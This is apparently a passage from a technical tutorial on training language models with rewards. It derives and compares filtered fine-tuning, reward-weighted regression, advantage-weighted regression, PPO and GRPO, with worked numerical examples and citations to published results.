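Filtering started as a practical shortcut, but Qin and Springenberg (2025) show in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* that fine-tuning on filtered data maximises a lower bound on a reinforcement learning objective. Their argument adapts an inequality that researchers had long used to derive reward-weighted methods.

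The reward in this argument is 1 if a response passes the threshold and 0 if it fails. The average reward is then the policy's acceptance rate, S(π). One can compute this rate from the data distribution μ by weighting each response by the ratio of its probabilities:

S(π) = E_μ[ (π(y | x) / μ(y | x)) · 1(r(x, y) > t) ]

Here 1(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula requires that μ can produce every response that π can. For any positive number z, z ≥ 1 + log z, with equality only at z = 1. Applying this to the ratio gives

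S(π) ≥ E_μ[ 1(r(x, y) > t) · log π(y | x) ] + constant

The constant depends on μ and the threshold but not on the policy. The other term is the negative of the average filtering loss, so lowering that loss raises the bound.

The bound is exact when π equals μ and becomes loose as the policy moves away. In the example, the reference model's acceptance rate and bound are both 0.40. After an exact fit at t = 0, the acceptance rate is 1 and the bound is 0.4 × (1 + log 2.5) = 0.77. A policy that gives B and C 10 percent each and D 80 percent also has an acceptance rate of 1, and its mean reward is 3.50, compared with 1.30 for the filtered policy, but its bound is only 0.12. The filtering loss is much worse for this policy than for the filtered one only because its proportions differ from those in the data.

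Whether the bound guarantees improvement also depends on where the responses came from. If the starting policy generated them, the bound equals that policy's acceptance rate at the start, so any policy that raises the bound must have a higher acceptance rate. This holds for the full data distribution but can fail on a finite sample. If the responses came from another source, the bound can start well below the true rate, and it can rise while the acceptance rate falls. Sampling again from the new policy makes the bound exact again, which gives repeated filtering an advantage over continued training on old data. The guarantee applies to the share of responses that pass the threshold, not to their average score, and its value depends on how good the reward model is.

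Qin and Springenberg propose tightening the bound by multiplying each accepted response's loss by π(y | x) / μ(y | x), recomputed as training proceeds. With exact weights, the update follows the gradient of the acceptance rate itself. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that these weights vary widely when the two distributions are far apart. A few responses can then dominate an update. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a version that limits the weights to between 0.2 and 1.8, which makes training steadier but makes the correction inexact. Qin and Springenberg report that their method outperformed plain fine-tuning on the same curated reasoning data, and that a model trained with it solved 66.7 percent of the 2024 AIME problems.

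## Reward-weighted regression: training on every response in proportion to its reward

A filter treats a response that barely passes the threshold the same as the best response in the dataset. Reward-weighted regression keeps every response and multiplies its supervised loss by a weight that grows with its reward:

RWR loss = −exp(r(x, y)/β) · log π(y | x)

Giving a response a weight of 2 has the same effect on the average loss as including it twice. Every weight is positive, so an update on a single response makes that response more probable, even if it is bad. As with filtering, bad responses lose probability only indirectly, when responses with larger weights take a larger share of the probability. Every token in a response gets the same weight, even those in a weak sentence of a good answer, because the reward model scores only the whole response.

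### From robot arms to language models

Reward-weighted regression goes back to the relative payoff procedure, a learning rule that Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 1989. Most reinforcement learning methods of this kind take small steps along a gradient, but this one can change a model's parameters a lot in one step. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, showed conditions under which it still always increases the mean reward. Their proof maps the procedure onto expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical method for fitting models with unobserved quantities.

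The mapping treats reward as a likelihood. Suppose that each response leads to an event called "success" with a probability proportional to some positive number u(x, y), such as exp(r(x, y)/β). If the current policy π_k writes the responses, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the successful ones:

q(y | x) = π_k(y | x) · u(x, y) / Σ_y′ π_k(y′ | x) · u(x, y′)

The E-step of the algorithm computes q, and the M-step fits a new policy by maximising the average of log π(y | x) under q. In practice, the developer does not need to compute q explicitly and can instead draw responses from π_k, weight each one by u, and run supervised fine-tuning.

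The average of u cannot fall from one round to the next, because for any policy π,

log Σ_y π(y | x) · u(x, y) ≥ Σ_y q(y | x) · log[ π(y | x) · u(x, y) / q(y | x) ]

The two sides are equal when π = π_k. The M-step never lowers the right-hand side, so the left-hand side is at least as high for the new policy as for π_k. Filtering is the special case in which u is 1 for accepted responses and 0 for the rest, so the average of u is the acceptance rate.

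Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, applied the idea to controlling robot arms. The method had to find motor commands that moved the hand along a chosen path while using little effort. On a simulated arm with three degrees of freedom, about two hours of training produced commands almost identical to the mathematically optimal ones. An arm with seven degrees of freedom took about six hours and followed the path nearly as well, though its commands were further from the optimum. Each command received its reward immediately, so the method did not have to account for later consequences. Training a language model on a reward model is similar if one treats the complete response as a single action.

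Peters and Schaal's weight, τ · exp(−τr), falls as r rises, so r in their formula must be a cost. Their τ corresponds to 1/β. After each round, they set τ to one divided by the weighted average cost, which made the weights more selective as the arm improved. In a small demonstration with one-dimensional states and actions, this adaptive version converged about four times as fast as one with a fixed τ. Hu and colleagues kept β fixed at 5 when they applied the method to a language model.

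### What an exact fit produces

Suppose that the reference model wrote the responses. For one prompt, the average loss is then

−Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) · log π(y | x)

The KL-penalised optimum from earlier is π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), so the product of the first two factors is Z(x) · π_opt(y | x). Substituting this gives

average loss = Z(x) · [ KL(π_opt ‖ π) + constant ]

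The constant does not depend on the policy, so the loss is lowest when the divergence is zero, and an exact fit produces π_opt. RWR reaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective without a KL term in its loss because the samples are drawn from π_ref and weighted by exp(r/β).

If the responses come from a distribution μ other than the reference model, the exact fit is μ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), rescaled to sum to one, and β controls how far the trained model drifts from μ instead of from the reference model. Hu and colleagues' stored responses apparently came from other sources, so even an exact fit would not have given them the KL-penalised optimum for their reference model. Real training also misses the target because the fit is imperfect and the sample lacks some responses.

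In the four-response example with β = 1, the weights are 0.37 for A, 2.72 for B, 7.39 for C and 54.6 for D. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.221, 0.815, 0.665 and 0.546, which add up to Z = 2.25. Dividing by Z gives a policy that writes A with probability 0.098, B with 0.363, C with 0.296 and D with 0.243. Its mean reward is 1.83 and its divergence from the reference model is 1.02 nats. Z is also the average weight, and a response becomes more probable if its weight is above this average. A's weight is far below it, so A's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.098, even though A's own loss term pushes that probability up.

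### Temperature and effective sample size

At β = 5 the weights range only from 0.82 for A to 2.23 for D, and the mean reward rises from −0.08 to just 0.23. A smaller β makes more use of the reward, but it concentrates the training on fewer responses. The effective sample size measures this concentration. For n responses with weights w₁ to wₙ, it is

effective sample size = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

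It equals n if all the weights are the same and approaches 1 if one response has nearly all the weight. For a filter, it is the number of accepted responses. The table assumes a sample of 100 responses in exactly the reference model's proportions: 60 As, 30 Bs, 9 Cs and 1 D.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL from reference (nats) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
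| RWR, β = 5 | 0.484 | 0.361 | 0.132 | 0.022 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 94 |
| RWR, β = 1.32 | 0.183 | 0.416 | 0.266 | 0.135 | 1.30 | 0.56 | 31 |
| RWR, β = 1 | 0.098 | 0.363 | 0.296 | 0.243 | 1.83 | 1.02 | 14 |
| RWR, β = 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.060 | 0.133 | 0.805 | 3.54 | 3.48 | 1.5 |
| Filter, reward above 0 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 1.30 | 0.92 | 40 |

With β = 1.32, RWR has the same mean reward as the filter but about 60 percent of its divergence. No policy with RWR's divergence has a higher mean reward, because the exact fit maximises the penalised objective. RWR's effective sample is somewhat smaller than the filter's because it relies more on the rare D.

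At β = 1, the single D holds 24 percent of the total weight. If the sample had two Ds, they would hold 39 percent, and if it had none, D would get no weight. The distribution that the policy learns therefore depends heavily on how many Ds happen to be sampled. A low effective sample size is a sign of this problem, but a high one doesn't guarantee that the data are adequate. If the D in the sample were a C instead, the effective sample size would rise from 14 to 41, even though the sample would no longer contain the best response.

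If rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the effective sample size is exp(−1/β²) times the actual sample size. This is 37 percent at β = 1, under 2 percent at β = 0.5, and 96 percent at β = 5, the value Hu and colleagues used. Most of their normalised scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5, which gives weights between 0.61 and 1.65. Even if all the variation in reward were between responses to the same prompt, an exact fit at β = 5 would raise the mean reward by only 0.2 standard deviations. Their RWR run was therefore close to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the whole dataset, and its low score is weak evidence of how RWR performs with a smaller β.

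### Repeated rounds

A developer can also run RWR online, as its inventors did, by sampling new responses from each new policy. If every fit is exact, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so after k rounds

π_k(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β)

Here ∝ means "proportional to". This is the KL-penalised optimum for a temperature of β/k. Two rounds at β = 1 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.5. In that policy, D has probability 0.81 and the divergence from the reference model is 3.48 nats. After a third round, D has probability 0.97. Each round keeps the new policy close to the previous one, but nothing keeps later policies close to the reference model, so repeating the process gradually removes the limit on drift.

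One way to keep the limit is to choose the number of rounds k in advance and use a temperature of kβ, since k rounds at that temperature end at the optimum for β. Another is to subtract β · log(π_k(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) from each reward before computing its weight, much as Dong and colleagues did before ranking responses in RAFT. The weight becomes exp(r/β) · π_ref/π_k. Because the responses are sampled from π_k, the π_k in the denominator cancels, and every round aims at the same π_opt.

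Repetition also makes better use of the data. Two rounds at β = 2 lead to the same policy as one round at β = 1, but with 100 responses per round, their effective sample sizes are about 62 and 59. A single round at β = 1 with 200 responses from the reference model would have an effective sample size of about 27. The two rounds do better because each makes a smaller change to the policy, and by the second round the policy already writes D more often.

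### The convergence theorem

With exponential weights and exact fits, the formula for π_k shows that the policy ends up writing only the highest-scoring response. Štrupl and colleagues proved a more general result for tasks with many steps, in which an action also affects what happens later. Their version of RWR uses the reward itself as the weight, so all rewards must be positive. For a single step, the update is

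π_k+1(y | x) = π_k(y | x) · r(x, y) / V_k(x)

where V_k(x) is the policy's mean reward on the prompt. In a task with many steps, the expected total of future rewards replaces r(x, y).

The new mean reward is the average of r² divided by the average of r, which works out to

V_k+1(x) = V_k(x) + Var_k(r) / V_k(x)

where Var_k(r) is the variance of the rewards under π_k. A variance cannot be negative, so the mean reward never falls, and it rises as long as the policy still writes responses with different rewards. Štrupl and colleagues extended this to many steps and proved that the policy's value converges to the best possible value. With finitely many states and actions, the remaining gap shrinks at least as fast as a geometric sequence, but convergence can be slower when actions vary continuously.

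This update requires positive rewards, so the rewards in the example have to be shifted first. Adding 2 to each gives 1, 3, 4 and 6, and one round then raises the mean reward on the original scale from −0.08 to 0.66. Adding 10 instead raises it only to 0.06, because the shifted rewards are nearly equal in relative terms. Štrupl and colleagues warn that a large shift can slow convergence in this way. Exponential weights avoid this problem within a prompt, since an added constant multiplies every weight by the same factor. They are therefore better suited to a reward model whose zero point is arbitrary.

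The theorem makes three strong assumptions: the policy can represent any distribution, each round uses the true expected rewards instead of sample estimates, and the starting policy gives every action some probability. Štrupl and colleagues tested the update on a small grid of rooms that met these conditions, and the policy converged smoothly. A neural network trained on a finite sample does not meet them, and in that case Štrupl and colleagues expect convergence to a local optimum at best.

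They also excluded exponential transformations of the reward, because these can change which action is best. Suppose one action always earns 1, while another earns 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher mean reward, 1 against 0.67. But if the weights are 3 to the power of the reward, the average weights are 3 and 3.67, so the second action ranks higher. Peters and Schaal had assumed that a suitable increasing transformation would leave the optimum unchanged.

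The counterexample requires randomness in the reward. A frozen reward model always gives the same response the same score, and exponentiating fixed scores does not change their order. The problem could return if the reward depended on a random event after the response, such as a user's reply. The more serious limitation for language models is that the theorem guarantees convergence to the highest reward, which is the collapse onto top-scoring answers that the KL penalty is meant to prevent.

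### Balancing the prompts

The average loss for a prompt contains the factor Z(x), the average weight of its responses. This factor makes no difference if the policy fits every prompt exactly. But a network has limited capacity and trains for a limited number of steps, so a better fit on one prompt can mean a worse fit on another. The prompts with the largest Z(x) then have the most influence.

The pairwise loss does not penalise adding a constant c(x) to all of a prompt's scores, but doing so multiplies Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β). In the earlier example, two prompts have the same four responses, and every score is 5 points higher on the first prompt than on the second. At β = 1, each response to the first prompt gets exp(5), or about 148, times the weight of the same response to the second, so the first prompt holds more than 99 percent of the total weight. The worst response to the first prompt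 has the same score, and so the same weight, as the best response to the second. At β = 5, the factor of 148 falls to 2.7.

Normalising the scores over the whole dataset does not correct this imbalance, just as it does not with a filter's threshold. Hu and colleagues kept the imbalance small by using a large β, but this also weakened the effect of reward differences between responses to the same prompt.

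One remedy is to divide each prompt's weights by their sum, so that every prompt has the same total weight. Another is to subtract the prompt's average reward, or an estimate of it, from each score before exponentiating. Subtraction removes differences in average reward between prompts, but prompts whose scores vary more will still have larger average weights. Both remedies share the drawbacks of best-of-n selection, because they discard any real information in the prompts' average rewards, and the best of several poor responses can still receive a large weight.

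### Advantage-weighted regression

The second remedy is central to advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, developed for simulated robots and animated characters. The weight in AWR is

exp((r(x, y) − V(x))/β)

in the notation for prompts and responses. V(x) is a baseline, the reward that one would expect on this prompt, and the difference r − V is the advantage. A response that does worse than expected has a negative advantage but still gets a positive weight, between 0 and 1.

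Peng and colleagues derive this weight by maximising the expected improvement over the policy that produced the data, subject to a limit on the KL divergence from that policy. The temperature β is the rate at which the maximum expected improvement grows as that limit is raised, per nat. In the example, a limit of 1.02 nats corresponds to β = 1. The derivation also divides each weight by Z(x), which would give every prompt the same average weight, but Peng and colleagues drop this factor from the final loss. The baseline V(x) partly replaces it. Because V(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt, it cancels in an exact fit and affects training only by changing how much each prompt counts.

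AWR also reuses old data. In each iteration, the current policy collects about 2,000 samples and adds them to a replay buffer that holds the latest 50,000. A second network, the value function, takes 200 gradient steps to predict the rewards in the buffer, and its predictions serve as the baseline. The policy then takes 1,000 steps of weighted regression on the same buffer. The buffer thus anchors the policy to a mixture of its past versions. If the buffer in the example held equal numbers of responses from the reference model and from the policy after one round at β = 1, a second round would give D a probability of 0.74 instead of 0.81. Peng and colleagues found that larger buffers made training more stable but could slow it down.

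In Peng and colleagues' tests, plain RWR did poorly on most tasks. On a simulated four-legged "ant", its average return was 181, compared with 1,161 for PPO and 5,067 for AWR. On a humanoid, RWR reached 509 and AWR 4,996, though soft actor-critic, a more complex method, reached 8,048. RWR did match AWR at making a simulated dog trot. When they removed parts of AWR one at a time, the baseline and the replay buffer mattered most. They also trained AWR offline on fixed datasets of a million steps each, and the policies it learned were as good as or better than those that had generated the data. These tasks involve many steps and small networks, so the size of the gains may not carry over to language models.

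Exponential weights sometimes become so large that a few samples destabilise training, so Peng and colleagues capped them at 20. In the four-response example at β = 1, this cap affects only D, whose weight falls from 54.6 to 20. The effective sample size rises from 14 to 32, but D's probability after an exact fit drops from 0.243 to 0.105 and the mean reward drops from 1.83 to 1.43. A cap therefore does the most harm when the best response is rare.

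When each prompt has only one response, weighting has the same memorisation problem as filtering. Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues (2021) proved in *Q-Value Weighted Regression* that an exact AWR fit to such data copies it, whatever the weights. The weights can then matter only through how the network generalises from one prompt to another.

Kozakowski and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a game in which the player sees a row of N bits and flips one at a time for five steps, earning 1 point for turning a 0 into a 1 and losing 1 for turning a 1 into a 0. With a long row, the same position almost never occurs twice, so the data contain one action per position. AWR began to do worse at N = 8, and with 20 to 30 bits it struggled to flip even one bit correctly. Their method, which still did well at N = 30, trains a network to estimate the value of any action, then samples several actions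 for each position and weights them all. A developer with a reward model can do the same for a language model by sampling several responses to each prompt, because the reward model can score any of them.

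## PPO: learning from responses the model writes during training

PPO keeps training on new responses from the policy, so a response that one update makes more likely appears more often in the next batch, and training can raise its probability again. A rare response, such as D in the four-response example, can become common this way if the policy generates it at least once.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO at OpenAI and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied it to GPT-2, with a reward model in place of a game score. OpenAI then used it for the InstructGPT models of 2022, and it became the dominant method for this stage of training. PPO alone had made the InstructGPT models worse on several public language benchmarks, so OpenAI also included some ordinary pretraining during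 PPO for the final models (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

### The four models

| Model | What it does | Does it learn during PPO? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Yes |
| Critic, or value model | Predicts from an unfinished response how much reward is still to come | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities from which the KL penalty measures drift | No |
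| Reward model | Scores finished responses | No |

The critic often starts as a copy of the reward model, as it did for InstructGPT and in the runs by Hu and colleagues. It can be smaller than the policy. OpenAI trained a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, partly because larger reward models were sometimes unstable in training, which made them poor starting points for the critic. After training, developers need only the policy.

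### One iteration

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the system stores the probability it gave each token.
2. The reward model scores each finished response.
3. The reference model computes its own probability for every token, and the system subtracts a KL penalty token by token.
4. The critic predicts the remaining reward at every token, and the system turns these predictions into an advantage for each token.
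5. The policy and the critic each take one or more update steps on the batch.
6. The system discards the batch, and the updated policy writes a new one.

After step 3, the reward for token t is

r_t = −β · log( π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t−1) / π_ref(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t−1) )

and the last token also receives the reward model's score, r(x, y). If the policy gives a token probability 0.2 where the reference model gives it 0.1, then at β = 0.05 the token costs 0.035 points. A token that the policy finds less likely than the reference model does earns a small bonus. Over a whole response, these rewards add up to r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). The average of that sum over the policy's responses is the objective J from the first section.

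Developers can also add their own rules at this point. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the required range. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which compares two ways to learn from preferences, recommends a large negative reward, such as −10, for responses that reach the length limit before finishing.

### The policy gradient

Let R(x, y) be the reward after the KL penalty. The policy's average reward on a prompt is the sum of π(y | x) · R(x, y) over all responses. Its gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises that average fastest. Since ∇ log π = ∇π / π,

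∇ Σ_y π(y | x) · R(x, y) = Σ_y π(y | x) · R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The last expression is an average over the policy's own responses, so the developer can estimate it from a sample without summing over every possible response. R also contains log π through the penalty, but the gradient of that part averages to zero. Each response contributes the same update as in supervised fine-tuning, multiplied by its reward. A negative reward reverses the update and makes the response less likely.

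Raw rewards make this estimate very noisy. If all the scores for a prompt lie between 99 and 101, the update tries to strongly raise the probability of every sampled response, and these effects cancel only over many samples. Subtracting a baseline, as AWR does, reduces the noise by replacing the reward with the advantage. A baseline that is the same for every response to a prompt doesn't change the average update. Probabilities always add up to one, so their changes add up to zero, which makes the average of ∇ log π zero.

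In the four-response example, the reference model's mean reward is −0.08, so the advantages at the first update are −0.92 for A, 1.08 for B, 2.08 for C and 4.08 for D. The KL penalty is zero because the policy still matches the reference model. D has the largest advantage, but a sample of 100 contains 30 Bs and one D, and the Bs' advantages add up to 32.4. Early training therefore moves probability mostly from A to B, and D affects the updates more as the policy writes it more often.

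The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the update can use a separate advantage A_t for each token:

policy gradient = E[ Σ_t A_t · ∇ log π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t−1) ]

### Reusing a batch: the probability ratio

The formula holds only for responses from the current policy, but PPO usually takes several steps on each batch. If π_old is the policy that wrote the batch, PPO corrects for the change by multiplying each advantage by the ratio

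ρ_t = π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t−1) / π_old(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t−1)

At the first step, every ratio is 1, so the gradient of ρ_t · A_t equals the policy gradient. At later steps, the ratio gives more weight to tokens that are more likely under the new policy than under the old one.

This correction is approximate because it accounts for the change in one token's probability but not for the change in the probability of the text before it. If each of 200 tokens becomes 2 percent more likely, the whole response becomes about 52 times as likely, yet every ratio in the loss is 1.02. Multiplying the ratios would be exact, but the products would vary so widely that a few responses could dominate an update. PPO therefore has to keep the new policy close to the old one.

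### The clipped objective

PPO does this by removing the incentive to move a ratio too far from 1. It maximises

E[ min( ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t ) ]

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. A common choice is ε = 0.2, which sets the limits at 0.8 and 1.2.

If a token had probability 0.10 when the policy wrote it and has probability 0.13 after a few updates, its ratio is 1.3. With an advantage of +1, the unclipped and clipped terms are 1.3 and 1.2, and the minimum is 1.2. The minimum stays at 1.2 for any probability above 0.12, so the gradient is zero there. With an advantage of −1, the terms are −1.3 and −1.2, and the minimum is −1.3, so the clip has no effect and the gradient still pushes the probability down.

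| New probability | Ratio | Objective if advantage is +1 | Objective if advantage is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.7, gradient raises it | −0.8, no gradient |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0, gradient raises it | −1.0, gradient lowers it |
| 0.13 | 1.3 | 1.2, no gradient | −1.3, gradient lowers it |

The gradient thus disappears only when the token's probability has already moved far enough in the direction indicated by its advantage. Because all tokens share the same network, an update for one token can accidentally make a bad token more likely, and PPO still corrects this.

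A token's probability can move past the clip's limit, because the clip stops pushing it further but does not pull it back, and updates for other tokens can still move it. The clip also limits drift only within a round, since the next round measures its ratios from the updated policy. If we treat each response in the example as a single token, D's probability could grow by a factor of 1.2 per round, from 1 percent to more than 24 percent after 18 rounds. By contrast, the KL penalty always measures drift from the same frozen reference model.

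Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 gave an average score of 0.82. Using the ratio alone gave −0.39, mainly because the score on one task was far below the random policy's. Replacing the clip with a penalty on the KL divergence from the old policy gave an average of 0.74 at best.

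Those policies were small networks that learned from scratch, and a pretrained language model may need less protection. In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) removed both the ratio and the clip from GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no critic. Average accuracy on five English mathematics benchmarks rose slightly for all three models they trained, including from 37.3 to 38.3 percent for the largest. On two Chinese benchmarks, two of the models improved and the third got worse. This is modest evidence, because the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained on only 1,800 problems. Xiong and colleagues found that adding the ratio alone to repeated filtering made results worse, while adding it together with the clip made them better.

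The clip probably matters more when training reuses each batch more often. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch. The main runs in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used a single update per batch because several passes made training unstable. With a single update, every ratio is 1, so the clip has no effect and the method reduces to the policy gradient with a critic.

### The critic and generalized advantage estimation

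Although the reward model gives a response only one score, the critic makes it possible to treat its tokens differently. At each point in a response it outputs V_t, its prediction of the total reward still to come if the current policy finishes the text. The change in this prediction when the policy adds a token is

δ_t = r_t + V_t+1 − V_t

with V equal to zero after the last token. A positive δ_t means that the response looks better after the token than it did before.

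One could use δ_t itself as the advantage, but the critic may be wrong. The alternative is to compare the reward that actually followed with the prediction V_t. This depends less on the critic, but it also gives every token credit or blame for everything the policy wrote later. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed a compromise:

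A_t = δ_t + λ · δ_t+1 + λ² · δ_t+2 + …

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. When λ is 0, the sum includes only the immediate change. When it is 1, the sum equals the reward that followed minus V_t. The full formula also discounts later rewards by a factor γ, but language-model developers commonly set γ to 1.

Suppose a four-token response gets a score of 0.5, ignoring the KL penalty. The critic predicts a reward of 1.0 at the start, but the second token introduces an error, and the prediction then falls sharply.

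| Token | Prediction before | Prediction or score after | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | +0.20 | −0.49 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −1.00 | −0.72 | −0.70 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.10 | +0.29 | +0.30 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

At λ = 0 the update discourages only the second token. At λ = 1 it also discourages the first, even though the first token was not a mistake. This noise averages out over many responses, because the same first token will also begin answers that go well, so updates with a large λ are right on average. Errors in the critic's predictions do not average out, so a small λ makes the updates steadier but can make them systematically wrong.

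The choice of λ matters more for long responses. At λ = 0.95, the last δ in a response, which contains the reward model's score, has a weight of less than 1 percent in the advantage estimate for a token 100 places earlier. For the early part of a long response, the model therefore learns almost entirely from the critic's estimates. This is a likely reason for a result in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model. With λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on mathematics problems. With λ = 1, it did nearly as well.

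The critic learns by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. The expected reward it is learning to predict changes whenever the policy does. Hu and colleagues gave the critic a learning rate 18 times that of the policy. In one set of runs described in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the policy wrote responses to 512 prompts at a time and trained on them 64 at a time, using critic predictions from the start of the round. Training became severely unstable because the critic was learning too slowly to supply reliable advantages. Recomputing the predictions before each update solved the problem.

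### Where the updates would stop

With exact optimisation, PPO ends at the KL-penalised optimum π_opt, the same distribution that an exact RWR fit produces from the reference model's responses.

The updates stop at π_opt because every response there has the same reward after the penalty, so every advantage is zero. In the four-response example at β = 1, this reward is 0.81 for all four responses. D's higher score exactly offsets its larger penalty for departing from the reference model. Away from the optimum, the advantages push the policy towards it. A policy that writes A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.20, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15 has advantages of −0.64, −0.03, 0.24 and 0.55. B's advantage is negative even though its reward is above zero, because the policy already writes B slightly too often.

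With no KL penalty, the advantage of D stays positive until the policy writes only D. The mean reward is then 4, and the divergence from the reference model is log 100, or 4.6 nats.

Actual runs stop before reaching the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues could check this in one experiment because the reward was a known sentiment classifier. They estimated the optimum by sampling many continuations from the original model and weighting them by exp(r/β), the same weights that RWR uses. After training on 2 million continuations, PPO fell well short of the best reward possible at its level of divergence, and further training closed most of the gap. At large divergences they could no longer estimate the optimum because it would have taken too many samples. PPO continued to reach higher rewards there because it sampled from a policy that had already moved away from the original model.

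The penalty may have little effect on the final policy when a run is short. Hu and colleagues set β to 0.01. At that value, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds under the optimal policy by e¹⁰⁰, so the optimal policy would almost always give the top-scoring answer to each prompt. Their short run and low learning rate probably limited the policy's drift more than the penalty did.

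### GRPO: the same loop without a critic

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), replaces the critic with a comparison among responses. The policy writes a group of G responses to each prompt, and the advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in the response gets this same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's online sampling, ratio and clip. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) presents the advantage as the only difference between the two methods. The original version of GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the token rewards directly into the loss, as Carrino and colleagues note.

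DeepSeek dropped the critic mainly because of the computing resources it needs. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a critic is typically as large as the policy. Without a critic, GRPO doesn't assign separate credit to separate tokens, a weakness that *A Brief Overview* (2026), a review of related training methods, points out. A wrong step in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the right steps. PPO at λ = 1 has much the same problem, though its baseline can still change from token to token.

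The group also provides only a rough baseline. Suppose the reference model in the example writes A, B, B and D. The mean reward is 1.25, and the advantages are −1.26 for A, −0.14 for each B and 1.54 for D. In a group of three As and one B, B's advantage would be 1.73, higher than D's in the first group. About 14 percent of groups of four would consist of one response repeated, and these provide no reward signal because every advantage is zero.

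Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages equally large whether a prompt's scores differ by hundredths of a point or by several points. With a learned reward model, the smaller differences may be mostly error.

Another problem is that GRPO averages its loss over the tokens of each response, so each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer is pushed down only a tenth as much as each token in a 100-token one. Training can therefore favour long wrong answers over short ones. *OR Else* (2026) cites Dr. GRPO, a corrected version that removes a bias towards longer responses.

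Other critic-free methods change the baseline or the clip. REINFORCE++ can use the mean reward of the whole batch as its baseline, as *MM-Doc-R1* (2026) describes, so it doesn't need several responses per prompt. But a batch mean, like a single filtering threshold, doesn't remove differences in reward level between prompts. The average update is still correct, because a constant baseline doesn't change it, but more samples are needed to average out the noise.

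DAPO, from ByteDance, raises the upper clip limit to encourage exploration. With the standard limit of 1.2, a token that starts at probability 0.01 stops receiving an upward gradient at 0.012, while one that starts at 0.5 receives it up to 0.6, so the clip slows rare tokens most in absolute terms. CISPO, which MiniMax developed for its M1 model, uses the capped ratio as a weight, so tokens beyond the limit still contribute to the update.

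### What developers use now

DeepSeek trained both V3 and R1 with GRPO, and most groups that tried to reproduce R1 also used it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of these attempts, names PPO and GRPO as the most widely used methods, but most of the replications it lists used GRPO. In March 2026, Carrino and colleagues called GRPO "a de facto standard" for teaching language models to reason. Its popularity is weak evidence that it works better. Xiong and colleagues observe that many projects adopted it without giving a reason, and suggest DeepSeek may have chosen it partly for continuity with its earlier work.

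Developers rarely use the 2024 version of GRPO unchanged. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), for instance, describes runs with a raised upper clip limit and no KL term. *APPO* (2026), a paper on training models that use tools, lists current alternatives including REINFORCE++, DAPO, CISPO and GiGPO (a critic-free method for tasks with many steps).

PPO with a critic is now used mostly in research. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports a PPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, with λ set to 1. *OR Else* (July 2026) tests a replacement for the clipped loss in both PPO and GRPO, which is possible because the choice of loss is independent of how one estimates the advantage. *MM-Doc-R1* mentions VRPO, a 2025 method that returns to a value model for training under noisy supervision. Most reward models trained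 on human comparisons give noisy supervision, so the case against the critic is weaker for them than for mathematics problems with checkable answers. These examples come from developers who publish their methods, so they don't show what companies use for their largest closed models.

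## Do the three methods aim at the same model?

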